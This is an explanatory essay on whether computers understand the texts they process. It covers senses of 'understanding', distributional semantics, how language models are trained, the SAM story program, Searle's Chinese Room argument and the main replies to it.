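# Can computers understand the texts they process? The Chinese Room argument, language models and the evidence from stories

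## What do "meaning", "understanding" and "intentionality" mean, and what does a language program compute?

Philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers disagree about whether computers understand the texts they process. Programs have answered questions about short stories since the 1970s, and language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, now summarise novels and hold conversations. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle used a thought experiment called the Chinese Room to argue that a computer could give all the right answers by following rules for handling symbols and still understand nothing. According to a later argument, no system can learn meaning from text alone. Both arguments have many critics, and some of the disagreement arises because "understand" and "meaning" each have several senses.

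Someone types a short story into a program: "Nadia waited forty minutes for her soup. It was cold when the waiter brought it. She paid the bill and left no tip. On her way out she told him the evening had been unforgettable." They ask whether Nadia enjoyed her dinner, and the program prints, "No, the service was slow and the soup was cold." Whether the program understood the story depends on which sense of "understand" is meant.

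### Three senses of "understand"

Saying that a program "understood" a text can mean only that it answers questions about the text well. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, mostly use the word this way. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes the field's approach as behavioural, meaning that researchers judge a system by whether it can perform tasks that people believe require understanding. One correct answer is weak evidence, since random guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. Correct answers to several hundred questions about unfamiliar stories would be much better evidence, though still only about the program's output.

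"Understanding" can also mean that the program represents what the story is about. Something inside it stands for the delay, the cold soup, the missing tip and the links between them. The artificial intelligence researcher Roger Schank, whose work prompted Searle's argument, used the word in this sense in 1978. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that he meant his program SAM could "create a linked causal chain of conceptualizations" representing the events of each story. A program that had merely stored the Nadia story together with its answer would understand it in the first sense but not in this one.

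Finding a representation is not quite enough, because a program might encode the cold soup somewhere and never use it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, therefore ask what information a model encodes internally and whether that information has any causal effect on the output. Representations also vary in depth. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) argues that the brain's language system builds only a shallow representation of meaning, and that deeper understanding needs further knowledge and cognitive machinery. Its clearest example of a system that has processed language only shallowly is GPT-2, an early language model.

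The remaining sense of "understanding" is conscious grasp, such as the experience a human reader may have of getting the joke in the last sentence. Searle came to tie understanding closely to consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can reject the tie. Running a program might then produce understanding without consciousness, while a sophisticated robot might be as conscious as a dog and understand no language. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that people have. It says that language models have rich internal representations but lack the experiential kind of understanding. More questions about Nadia would test for understanding in the first sense, and examining the program's internal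 states would provide evidence about the second. Van Duijn and colleagues note that there is no agreed measure of consciousness.

### Aboutness, form and meaning

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something. A desire for chocolate is about chocolate, and a thought can be about something that does not exist, such as Harry Potter. The term does not mean doing something on purpose, despite its resemblance to the ordinary word "intention".

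Searle distinguished original from derived intentionality. A hungry person's wish for soup has original intentionality because it is about soup whether or not anybody interprets it. The word "soup" on a shopping list is about soup only because people write and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Searle held that the states of a computer also have only derived intentionality. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction and held that all intentionality is derived, including that of human minds.

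Form is the observable side of language, such as ink marks, sounds or the bytes in a file. In ordinary grammar, syntax is sentence structure, which tells us that the cat does the biting in "cat bites dog". In arguments about computers, people use the word more broadly, for the shapes and arrangement of any symbols and for rules that depend only on these. "If the story contains 'cold' and the question contains 'enjoyed', print 'No'" is a syntactic rule in this wider sense, because a person could follow it in a script they cannot read.

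Semantics concerns what symbols mean, including what they refer to and when sentences are true. For example, "The soup was cold" is true if the soup in question was cold. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, define two words as synonyms if swapping them never changes the situations in which a sentence is true, as with "car" and "automobile". They add that probably no two words are absolutely identical in meaning, since "H2O" would look odd in place of "water" in a hiking guide.

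Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, gives the example "The cat is sleeping", spoken at 5:35 p.m. on 14 November 2025, where "cat" picks out one particular cat, Lola. The sentence's conventional meaning, which stays the same from speaker to speaker, is that some cat the situation singles out is asleep. Its communicative intent is whatever the speaker wanted to get across on that occasion, perhaps that a visitor should turn the music down. A dictionary and a grammar supply the conventional meaning, but not the reference or the communicative intent.

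Nadia's "unforgettable" works the same way. Conventionally it means that one will not forget the evening, which may be true, but she intends it as a complaint. Pragmatics is the study of how people get from the words to the intent. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of someone who praises a coworker only for always being on time. Listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation needs (the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity), so they conclude that punctuality was the only good thing the speaker could think of.

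Grounding is whatever connects symbols to things other than symbols, such as seeing Lola while someone says her name. Boleda separates two questions about grounding: whether a model's knowledge comes only from text, and whether the model can work out which cat a speaker is referring to. Training a model on millions of cat photographs would change the answer to the first question but might do little for the second. Philosophers have rival theories about what makes a word refer to anything at all.

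### From labels to counts

For a long time the usual way to process a text was an NLP pipeline, a chain of programs in which each one works on the output of the last. Van Duijn and colleagues list typical steps, and the Nadia story can go through them:

- Tokenization splits the text into tokens, here words and punctuation marks.
- A parser works out the grammar and labels "Nadia" as the subject of "waited".
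- Named entity recognition marks "Nadia" as a person.
- Coreference resolution links "it" to the soup and "him" to the waiter.
- Sentiment analysis estimates the emotional tone. A crude version that looks words up in a list might well score "unforgettable" as praise.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) also covers labelling events, times and semantic roles (who did what to whom). The result is a table of labels, links and counts. It may capture much of what happened in the restaurant, but only in categories that somebody chose beforehand.

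The alternative is to derive the categories from the text. This approach relies on the distributional hypothesis, that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris wrote in 1954 that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds "roughly to the amount of difference in their environments". J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the idea with "ongchoi", a word few English speakers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic, that it is superb over rice and that its leaves go with salty sauces will correctly guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts. As Boleda explains, the hypothesis is strictly that similar meanings cause similar patterns of use. The program works in the other direction, inferring similar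 meanings from similar use.

To do this a program needs a measure of how strongly two words attract each other. Raw counts will not serve, since "the" occurs near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all pairs that join word w to neighbour c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain w and c. Suppose a program has collected 10,000 pairs, each made of a word and one of its neighbours. "Waiter" occurs in 100 of them, "tip" in 50, and both occur in 20. The probabilities are then 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. If the two words occurred independently, the probability of finding them together would be 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005. The observed probability is 40 times as large, so the score is log₂(0.002 / 0.00005), or about 5.3 bits.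 Each extra bit means another doubling over chance. A score of 0 means that the words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance.

The measure is known to be unreliable for rare words. If two words occur only once each in the 10,000 pairs, and in the same pair, that single co-occurrence gives them a score of log₂(10,000), about 13.3 bits. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, which traces the measure to Fano's work of 1961, describes the usual corrections, such as inflating the probabilities of rare neighbours or adding a small constant to every count. It also explains that many programs replace negative scores with zero because it takes an enormous amount of text to show that two rare words occur together less often than chance would predict.

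The calculation does not depend on what a waiter is. If someone replaced "waiter" with "xqz" throughout the collection, the score would still be 5.3 bits.

### Word vectors

A list of such scores or counts, one for each possible neighbour, is a word vector, also called an embedding. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia for four words, of which these are a part:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
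|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a point in a space with five dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two rows measures how alike they are. With counts like these, the cosine runs from 0, for words that share no neighbours, to 1, for words whose neighbours occur in the same proportions. "Cherry" and "strawberry" have a cosine of about 0.97, and "cherry" and "digital" about 0.02. Real vectors of this type have tens of thousands of dimensions, and most of their values are zero. Newer methods such as word2vec (2013) learn much shorter vectors by training a small neural network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word.

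These vectors reproduce a fair amount of human behaviour. According to Boleda, they match people's judgements of which words are similar, and they predict that people respond faster to "doctor" just after "hospital". Their main defect is that each word gets a single vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the computer device.

### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. In present models the tokens are often pieces of words, which lets a fixed vocabulary cover rare names. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, sets out the standard factorisation:

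P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_(T−1))

The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of each later token given all the tokens before it. A program that can estimate these probabilities can also write text by picking a token according to them, adding it to the text and repeating.

Early language models estimated the probability of each word, given the words before it, by counting sequences in a body of text. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, almost none of which anyone has ever written, so these models used only the previous two or three words. Neural networks instead learn a function that can give sensible probabilities even for sequences absent from the training text. Most current ones use the transformer, a 2017 design whose attention mechanism compares the words of a passage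 with one another. The vector for a word therefore depends on its context. For example, "play" has a different vector in "the children play" than in "theatrical play".

Pretraining starts with random values for the network's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. The program computes a probability for every token that might come next in a real text, then receives the actual next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits. An optimisation procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. This process repeats over up to trillions of tokens, and no person has to label the data because the correct answer is always the next token in the text.

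Predicting some continuations takes little more than familiarity with phrases, as in Schüle's example of "the cat sat on the", followed by "mat". In another of Schüle's examples, "what is the capital of France?", followed by "Paris", a good prediction depends on a fact. The training penalty favors any computation that gets the continuation right, without specifying which one.

### Training on more than text

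A model that has only been pretrained continues documents, so it may answer a question with more questions if documents with such a question usually continue that way. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, stress the limits of a model trained only to predict the next word, and developers now add several more stages of training.

In instruction tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. Preference tuning works on whole responses. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to favour answers that the second model scores highly. For mathematics and programming, a checking program can replace the second model, awarding +1 if the solution is correct or the code works and −1 if not. Many models also take in images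 and sound, using a separate component to turn patches of a picture or slices of a recording into vectors that the network can process alongside those for words.

| Training stage | What the model receives | What enters besides running text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Web pages, books, program code | Nothing |
| Instruction tuning | Requests with good answers | Somebody's choice of examples |
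| Preference tuning | Scores for whole answers | Judgements about which answer is better |
| Checkable tasks | A reward for each attempt | Whether the code works or the sum is right |
| Images and sound | Pictures and recordings, often with text | Recorded light and sound |

Researchers disagree about how much the training stages after pretraining matter for meaning. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, a model gets its world knowledge and fluency from pretraining, while instruction tuning mostly teaches it the question-and-answer format. Schüle likewise holds that training on human feedback adjusts the model's output but leaves its core semantic capabilities largely unchanged, though Schüle notes that the philosophers Mollo and Millière disagree.

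The products people use add other components to a trained network. *Six misconceptions about large language models* lists the usual ones, including search, outside memory and tools that let the system act. A model that runs code and gets back an error message has received a response from something other than a writer. However, van Duijn and colleagues observe that the response arrives mostly as more text and changes the parameters only if developers train on it afterwards. Unlike GPT-2, from 2019, a chat service that receives the Nadia story today is usually not a text-only predictor.

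## What was the Chinese Room argument, and which program was it aimed at?

Searle aimed the Chinese Room argument at SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, a program that answered questions about restaurant meals. Roger Schank moved to Yale University in 1974 to work on models of human memory with the social psychologist Robert Abelson, and by 1975 their students had a working version of SAM.

### How SAM processed a story

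People who tell a story leave most of it out. If a man ordered lobster and left a large tip, listeners assume without being told that he ate the lobster. To account for this kind of everyday knowledge, Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, introduced the script, a stored sequence of the events that normally make up a familiar situation. The restaurant script in *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of lecture notes on SAM and related programs, has seven events: the customer goes to the restaurant, sits down, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Scripts also have roles, such as customer and waiter, and props, such as the menu.

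In *What Makes Sam Run?* (1975), Wendy Lehnert, one of the graduate students who built SAM, published a story the program had processed, with ten questions and SAM's answers. In the story, John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. The waiter comes to the table, John orders lobster, and the food arrives quickly. John leaves a large tip and goes. The story does not mention John eating or paying the bill.

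SAM worked through such a story in stages:

1. A parser translated each sentence into a notation called conceptual dependency, which describes events using a small set of basic acts. For example, "The hostess gave John a menu" became an ATRANS, a transfer of possession, with the hostess as giver and John as receiver. Sentences that described the same event in different words came out the same.
2. A second component replaced each person and thing with a token, so that later mentions of John would lead back to the same entry.
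3. The script applier compared the events with key patterns in its stored scripts. John's trip to a restaurant matched the restaurant script and activated it.
4. The applier then predicted what was likely to come next and fitted each new event into the script. John filled the role of customer and the lobster became the meal.
5. Where the story skipped a step, the applier copied the step from the script. The result was a causal chain, in which each state makes the next action possible and each action brings about the next state.

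SAM answered questions by searching this structure. These are some of its answers, slightly shortened:

| Question | Answer | How SAM found it |
|---|---|---|
| What did John eat? | Lobster | The script supplied the eating, and the story supplied the food |
| What happened when the hostess gave John a menu? | He read it, and the waiter saw him and went to the table | SAM returned the part of the chain between that event and the next one in the story |
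| Why did John pay the bill? | So he could leave | SAM looked up the next goal in the script |
| Did the waiter give John a menu? | No, the hostess did | SAM worked out which part of the question mattered |

The last answer took the most work. A plain "no" would have been correct, but a person would normally add who did bring the menu. Lehnert's rule was to focus on whatever the script leaves open. A restaurant customer always gets a menu, but a waiter, a hostess or even the cook might bring it, so the question is probably about who brought it. SAM searched the story for the fixed part of the question, that someone brought a menu, and reported who had brought it.

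The program could do very little beyond this. Lehnert recalls in a later memoir, *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*, that the 1975 version had one script and only the vocabulary it needed for two or three stories. The students had tried its question-answering rules only on the questions they presented. They wrote the stories to suit the program, and its only information about lobsters and hamburgers was a label that classed both as food. Later versions had more scripts, which created the problem of choosing the right one. *Understanding Connected Text* gives an example from a related program, FRUMP, which read the headline "Pope's death shakes the Western Hemisphere" and reported an earthquake.

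Even in stories set in restaurants, some questions were too hard. Lehnert imagined a waiter who drops a hamburger on the floor on the way from the kitchen, and a customer who eats it anyway. A person asked why might suggest that the customer had not seen it fall. To find that answer, a program must detect that something odd has happened and construct an explanation that is in no script. Lehnert described both problems as far from solved.

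The Yale group used the word "understand". Schank and Abelson wrote in 1975 that SAM could use scripts "to understand". In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, they added that SAM could understand any story for which it had the knowledge if all stories were made of scripts, but that many are not. According to Lehnert, nobody at Yale thought of SAM as more than a demonstration prototype. SAM could be only a prototype and still understand stories if "understand" means building a representation of a story's events, as it did for Schank. Searle asked whether a program like SAM could understand a story the way a person does.

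### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) described Schank's program using two stories of his own. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. In the other, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves the waitress a large tip. Neither story says whether he ate it, but people who are asked will answer "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. Searle accepted that Schank's machines could give such answers too. *Understanding Connected Text* describes SAM processing a story about a burnt hamburger and answering that John did not eat it because it was overdone and did not pay because he was angry.

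Searle distinguished two views of what such a program achieves. On the weak AI view, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because it makes theories precise enough to test. On the strong AI view, a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. Applied to SAM, this second view implies that the machine understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. Searle added in a footnote that he was not attributing these claims to Schank.

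Searle tested the theory by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. He knew no Chinese, and he imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Finally he gets a third batch and more English rules, which tell him which symbols to hand back in response. He can follow all these rules by recognising the shapes of the symbols.

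Without telling Searle, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he returns answers and the English rules the program. If the story were the one about John, one rule might be to find a certain shape in the second batch and copy out the shape beside it. By following it, Searle would write the Chinese word for "lobster" without knowing that it was the name of a food, or even that someone had asked him a question.

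The people outside also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. In time the programmers become so good at writing rules, and Searle so good at following them, that his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Anyone who sees only the answers will think he is equally good at both languages. Searle says he understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones.

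Against the first claim of strong AI, Searle argued that Schank's computer understands nothing either, since it has nothing that he lacks when he is following the rules. Against the second, he argued that the program cannot be a sufficient explanation of understanding, because in the room the program runs without any understanding. He was more careful about whether symbol manipulation might be part of how people understand English. He thought there was no reason to believe it, but admitted that he had not shown it to be false.

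Searle agreed with some critics that understanding comes in degrees. He said that he understood stories in English well, in French less well, in German still less well and in Chinese not at all, and that the computer, like his car and his adding machine, understood nothing. In his account, the English speaker knows what the words refer to, for example that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, and the man with the rulebook does not. The 1980 argument is therefore mainly about intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's later claims to have shown something about consciousness go beyond what the original argument directly supports.

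Earlier writers had used similar thought experiments. In the *Monadology*, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. A closer precedent is "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, who wrote as A. Dneprov. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Searle imagined himself doing the machine's work, rather than watching it as Leibniz's visitor does, so he could report whether following the program had taught him any Chinese.

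### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a narrow argument, which stays close to the room, from a wider one about symbols and meaning. The narrow argument goes roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for speaking Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to any computing system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
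3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 spells out what strong AI claims, and the thought experiment supports premise 2. Searle also concedes a lot to his opponents by supposing that somebody has written a program for fluent Chinese, which was far beyond what SAM could do, and that a person could carry it out.

The argument assumes that Searle is the "computing system" in premise 1, which is supposed to end up understanding Chinese. Supporters of strong AI had not been clear about what this system was. In a 1978 paper, Schank attributed understanding to the computer in the title but to the program in the text. If the system is the program, or Searle together with the rulebook and his notes, then Searle's ignorance of Chinese proves less than it seems to. The most common reply to the argument starts from this point.

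### The wider argument

The 1980 article already contains the claim that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics". Searle later turned this into a formal argument that does not mention Chinese or stories. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, an article for *Scientific American*, set it out as three axioms and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are syntactic: their rules mention only the symbols.
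2. Human minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax alone neither constitutes semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs alone neither constitute minds nor are enough to produce them.

Searle assumed the first two axioms. He took the first from the definition of a program and illustrated it with the kind of instruction Alan Turing used in his theory of computation, such as to print a 0, move one square left and erase a 1. He called the second a reminder of an obvious fact. He thought the Chinese Room had demonstrated the third.

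However, Searle also wrote that the third axiom is "true by definition" at one level, which is a much weaker defence. If "syntax" means form without meaning, a description of a program's syntax will not mention any meanings, but it does not follow that running the program cannot produce them. A builder can end up with a staircase by following a list of where to lay every brick, even if the list never mentions a staircase.

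The third axiom therefore depends on the thought experiment. To refute the claim that the right syntax is always enough for semantics, Searle needed only one case with the right syntax and no semantics, and he offered the room as that case. The room is a counterexample only if nothing in it understands Chinese, so the wider argument has the same main weakness as the narrow one.

Computers nevertheless seem to work with meanings, which Searle attributed to derived intentionality. When a machine answers "2 plus 2 equals?" with "4", only the people who programmed it or read its output take the symbol to stand for a number. Likewise, only those people would take SAM's answer "Lobster" to refer to a lobster.

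### Machines that think

Searle believed that machines can think, though people often take him to have said the opposite. "We are precisely such machines," he wrote in his 1980 article. He thought a man-made machine could think too if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and perhaps even if it had a quite different chemistry. Martians, he suggested, might have minds although their brains were made of other stuff. He regarded this as a matter for experiment, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

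Searle agreed that a digital computer could think, because brains think and a brain counts as a digital computer under some description. He denied only that something could think solely because it was running the right program.

The 1990 article adds another axiom, that brains cause minds. From this, Searle inferred that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of a brain. He compared this to saying that an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast. The comparison leaves open what the engine is made of. But Searle acknowledged that science knew little about how brains produce mental states, and without that knowledge we cannot check whether a given computer has the required causal powers.

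He was sure that a program could not supply these powers, because a program is a pattern that people can carry out in any material. A computer made of water pipes, or of old beer cans powered by windmills, could in principle run the same program as an electronic one. Searle thought strong AI was a form of dualism, since it treats the mind as separable from the physical brain. He also accused its supporters of confusing simulation with duplication. He argued that a simulation of understanding need not understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet and a program that models digestion will not digest a pizza.

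The Chinese Room argument does not count against weak AI. Searle said in 1980 that he had no objection to weak AI, at least for the purposes of his article, and in 1990 he compared computer models of the mind to computer models of the weather or the economy. A psychologist could accept the argument and still use SAM to test a theory about how readers fill in missing events.

### Why a better program would make no difference

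Searle wrote that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs. He applied it equally to Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s conversation program ELIZA, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, and any other simulation of the mind that a computer can run. Replacing SAM's crude scripts with a better rulebook would not change the result, because Searle, in the room, would still follow the rules by looking at the symbols' shapes and would not know what the symbols mean.

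The 1990 version drops the restaurant. The man in the room answers questions such as what his favourite colour is, and passes the Turing test, which a machine passes if an expert cannot tell its performance from a human's. Searle had also begun to consider neural networks, in which many simple units work in parallel. He gave two reasons why his argument would still apply to them. First, a machine that takes one step at a time can compute anything a parallel machine can, so one man with a rulebook could do the same computation. Second, a gymnasium full of English speakers could carry out the units' operations and return correct Chinese answers, though nobody in it would speak Chinese.

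A language model is also a neural network, and a person could in principle work through its calculations by hand. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, or piece of a word, needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one. At one operation per second, that would take more than 6,000 years. Unlike SAM's rulebook, this one would contain no restaurant script, only a huge table of numbers set by training and instructions for combining them. But Searle's argument does not depend on whether a person or a training procedure chose the contents of the rulebook, or on how long it takes to follow.

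Searle was still restating the argument in 2010. By the time he died in September 2025, language models could hold long conversations about almost anything. This does not refute him, because he had assumed from the start that the machine's answers were perfect, but it does make his example harder to picture. A reader can easily imagine following SAM's rules for a page-long story without learning anything from them, but can't imagine carrying out a program that can discuss any subject in fluent Chinese. Searle concludes that the person following the rules would understand nothing in either case, and many of his critics deny that he is justified in drawing the same conclusion about both.

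## Do the standard replies to the Chinese Room succeed?

Searle tried out the Chinese Room argument on several groups of artificial intelligence researchers before he published it, and his 1980 article answers six of their replies. Those early replies have had the most attention ever since, although 27 commentaries appeared alongside the article and well over a hundred papers had followed by the mid-1990s. Nearly all the critics accept that the man in the room understands no Chinese. They disagree with Searle about what follows from that:

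| Reply | Does the man understand Chinese? | Does anything in the original room? | What the critics dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | No | Yes, the man, rulebook and notes together | The step from the man to the whole system |
| Virtual mind | No | Possibly, a mind that the running program creates | The step from the man to every mind present |
| Robot | No | No | That a computer with a body would do no better |
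| Brain simulator | No | No | That a program copying a brain would do no better |
| Other minds | Beside the point | Yes, by the test we use on people | That we may set the answers aside |
| Intuition | Probably not | We cannot tell by imagining it | That our reaction to the story is evidence |

Searle offered the room as a proof that running a program is never enough for understanding. A critic therefore only needs to find a gap in the argument, which is much easier than showing that some computer understands Chinese.

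### The systems reply

Supporters of the systems reply say that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stock of Chinese symbols and his scratch paper. They compare him to a computer's central processor and argue that his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it. Searle was embarrassed to have to answer this, because he could not see how a man who does not understand Chinese could form, together with some bits of paper, something that does.

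Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and all the symbols, does every calculation in his head and leaves the room. The man now contains the entire system, but he still does not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle concluded that the system does not understand Chinese either, "because the system is just a part of him".

This conclusion assumes that if a person cannot do something, no part of the person can do it. The philosopher Jack Copeland argued in 2002 that a part might well be able to. In the example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modules in our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though most good fielders could not solve one on paper. Likewise, something inside Searle might understand Chinese even though Searle himself does not.

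Searle anticipated this reply. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. The English one knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. The Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and the dispute is about what the Chinese subsystem knows. If asked in Chinese what the story was about, the subsystem would answer that it was about a restaurant. Searle would not count that answer as knowledge, and he may be right, but he needs a reason that doesn't depend on what the man says he knows.

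Searle's better objection was that nobody had given him grounds for believing he contained a subsystem that understood Chinese. The only grounds he could find were that the answers were correct and that a program connected them to the questions, and he was challenging the idea that these are enough. If they were, he added, we might have to credit the stomach with understanding, since at some level of description it too processes information and runs any number of programs.

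The stomach example is the weaker part of this argument. Ned Block, David Chalmers and other philosophers have replied to similar examples that a real computer's states would have to change as its program specifies for every possible input, not just the inputs it happens to receive. Someone might find a way to interpret one afternoon's digestion as a conversation, but that interpretation would almost certainly fail at the next meal.

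It is harder for the systems reply to give grounds for thinking that the system understands. In *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) accuses Searle's critics of projecting an interpretation onto symbols, as people do with tea leaves, and then defending it by reading off more of the same interpretation. This is a fair complaint about anyone who treats the room's fluent answers as conclusive evidence of understanding, but it does not repair Searle's proof. Neither Searle's example of the memorised rulebook nor the systems reply establishes whether the system understands.

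### The virtual mind reply

Defenders of the virtual mind reply think a program for Chinese might create a mind that is neither the man nor the room, just as a games console can run a game with a clever character and a stupid one without being either character. Marvin Minsky suggested something like this when the Chinese Room argument first appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), a one-page note, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, calls the man who has memorised the rules Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". In Stevenson's story the two characters take turns with one body, whereas here Hyde carries out the program that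 specifies Jekyll. McCarthy did not list the other conditions, so his note does more to suggest where understanding might be found than to show that it is there.

The philosopher David Cole gave the fullest argument for distinguishing the two. Searle borrowed his example from Schank's program, which answered only questions about other people's dinners. But a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories, beliefs and tastes would not affect them. Cole then supposes that the program also answers questions in Korean, that these answers show different memories and opinions from the Chinese ones, and that each speaker denies knowing the other's language. Two speakers with incompatible traits cannot both be Searle or both be the one system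 that produces them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole concludes only that if the program creates any understanding, the one who understands is not Searle. The example does not show that the program creates understanding. A novelist can invent two characters who disagree about everything and speak different languages without creating any new minds. The answers about breakfast might be fiction of this kind, though nobody in the room is inventing it.

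To test Searle's proof, though, the critics need only the conditional. Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out two separate minds existing at once, and that he had not adequately answered the point. Chalmers calls the man a "demon" who merely makes one state lead to the next, so that his own thoughts are irrelevant. On the other side, the physicist Roger Penrose imagines the whole population of India carrying out the program and finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding would arise without affecting the consciousness of anyone taking part. Many people will share his reaction, but a reaction is weaker than the proof Searle had promised.

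### The robot reply

Researchers at Yale accepted that Schank's program understood nothing and proposed a different machine. It would be a computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, able to hammer nails and eat. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or tasted one, and the robot could learn in much the same way.

Searle's first objection to the robot reply was that it gives up the claim he was attacking. If the robot needs a camera to understand, then manipulating symbols is not enough. He was right, at least about strong AI as he had defined it.

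Searle went further and argued that the robot would not understand anything. He imagined the man inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and handles them like any other symbols.

Jerry Fodor, who agreed with Searle about the original room, thought this part of the answer was a fallacy. In his 1980 commentary, he granted that a man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of link between a symbol and the world, but argued that it does not follow that every link is wrong. According to one of several theories of reference, "hamburger" refers to hamburgers because hamburgers reliably cause certain states in the speaker. If that theory is right, the word refers as long as the causal chain exists, even if some component in the chain does not know about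 it, just as cells in the human optic nerve presumably do not know what their signals are about.

The robot case also makes it harder to treat the man's understanding as the one that matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a giant robot of this sort smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside, looks up rules in his notebooks. Nobody would hold him responsible, because he does not see what the robot sees or decide what it does. It would also be odd to ask him what the robot's words mean.

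Searle is therefore right that the robot reply cannot save the claim that a program alone is enough for understanding. But his answer to the reply gives no independent reason to think that a computer with the right connections to the world would fail to understand, because he again infers this from what the man in the room does not know.

### The brain simulator reply

Other critics changed the program instead. They imagined one that copies, neuron by neuron, what happens in a Chinese speaker's brain while the speaker listens to a story. If a machine running this program does not understand the story, they asked, how can we say that the Chinese speaker does?

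The brain simulator reply imagines a program that simulates the neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought this an odd suggestion from supporters of strong AI, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. In response, he imagined the man operating water pipes instead of handling symbols, with a connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The program tells the man which valves to open, and the pipes eventually produce an answer in Chinese. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that the system copies the pattern of the neurons' firing but not their power to cause mental states.

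In the original room, Searle could report from the inside that he understood nothing, but nobody can report from inside the pipes. We are supposed to see that they understand nothing just by looking at them, but Leibniz's visitor to the mill would conclude the same about a human brain if he walked through one.

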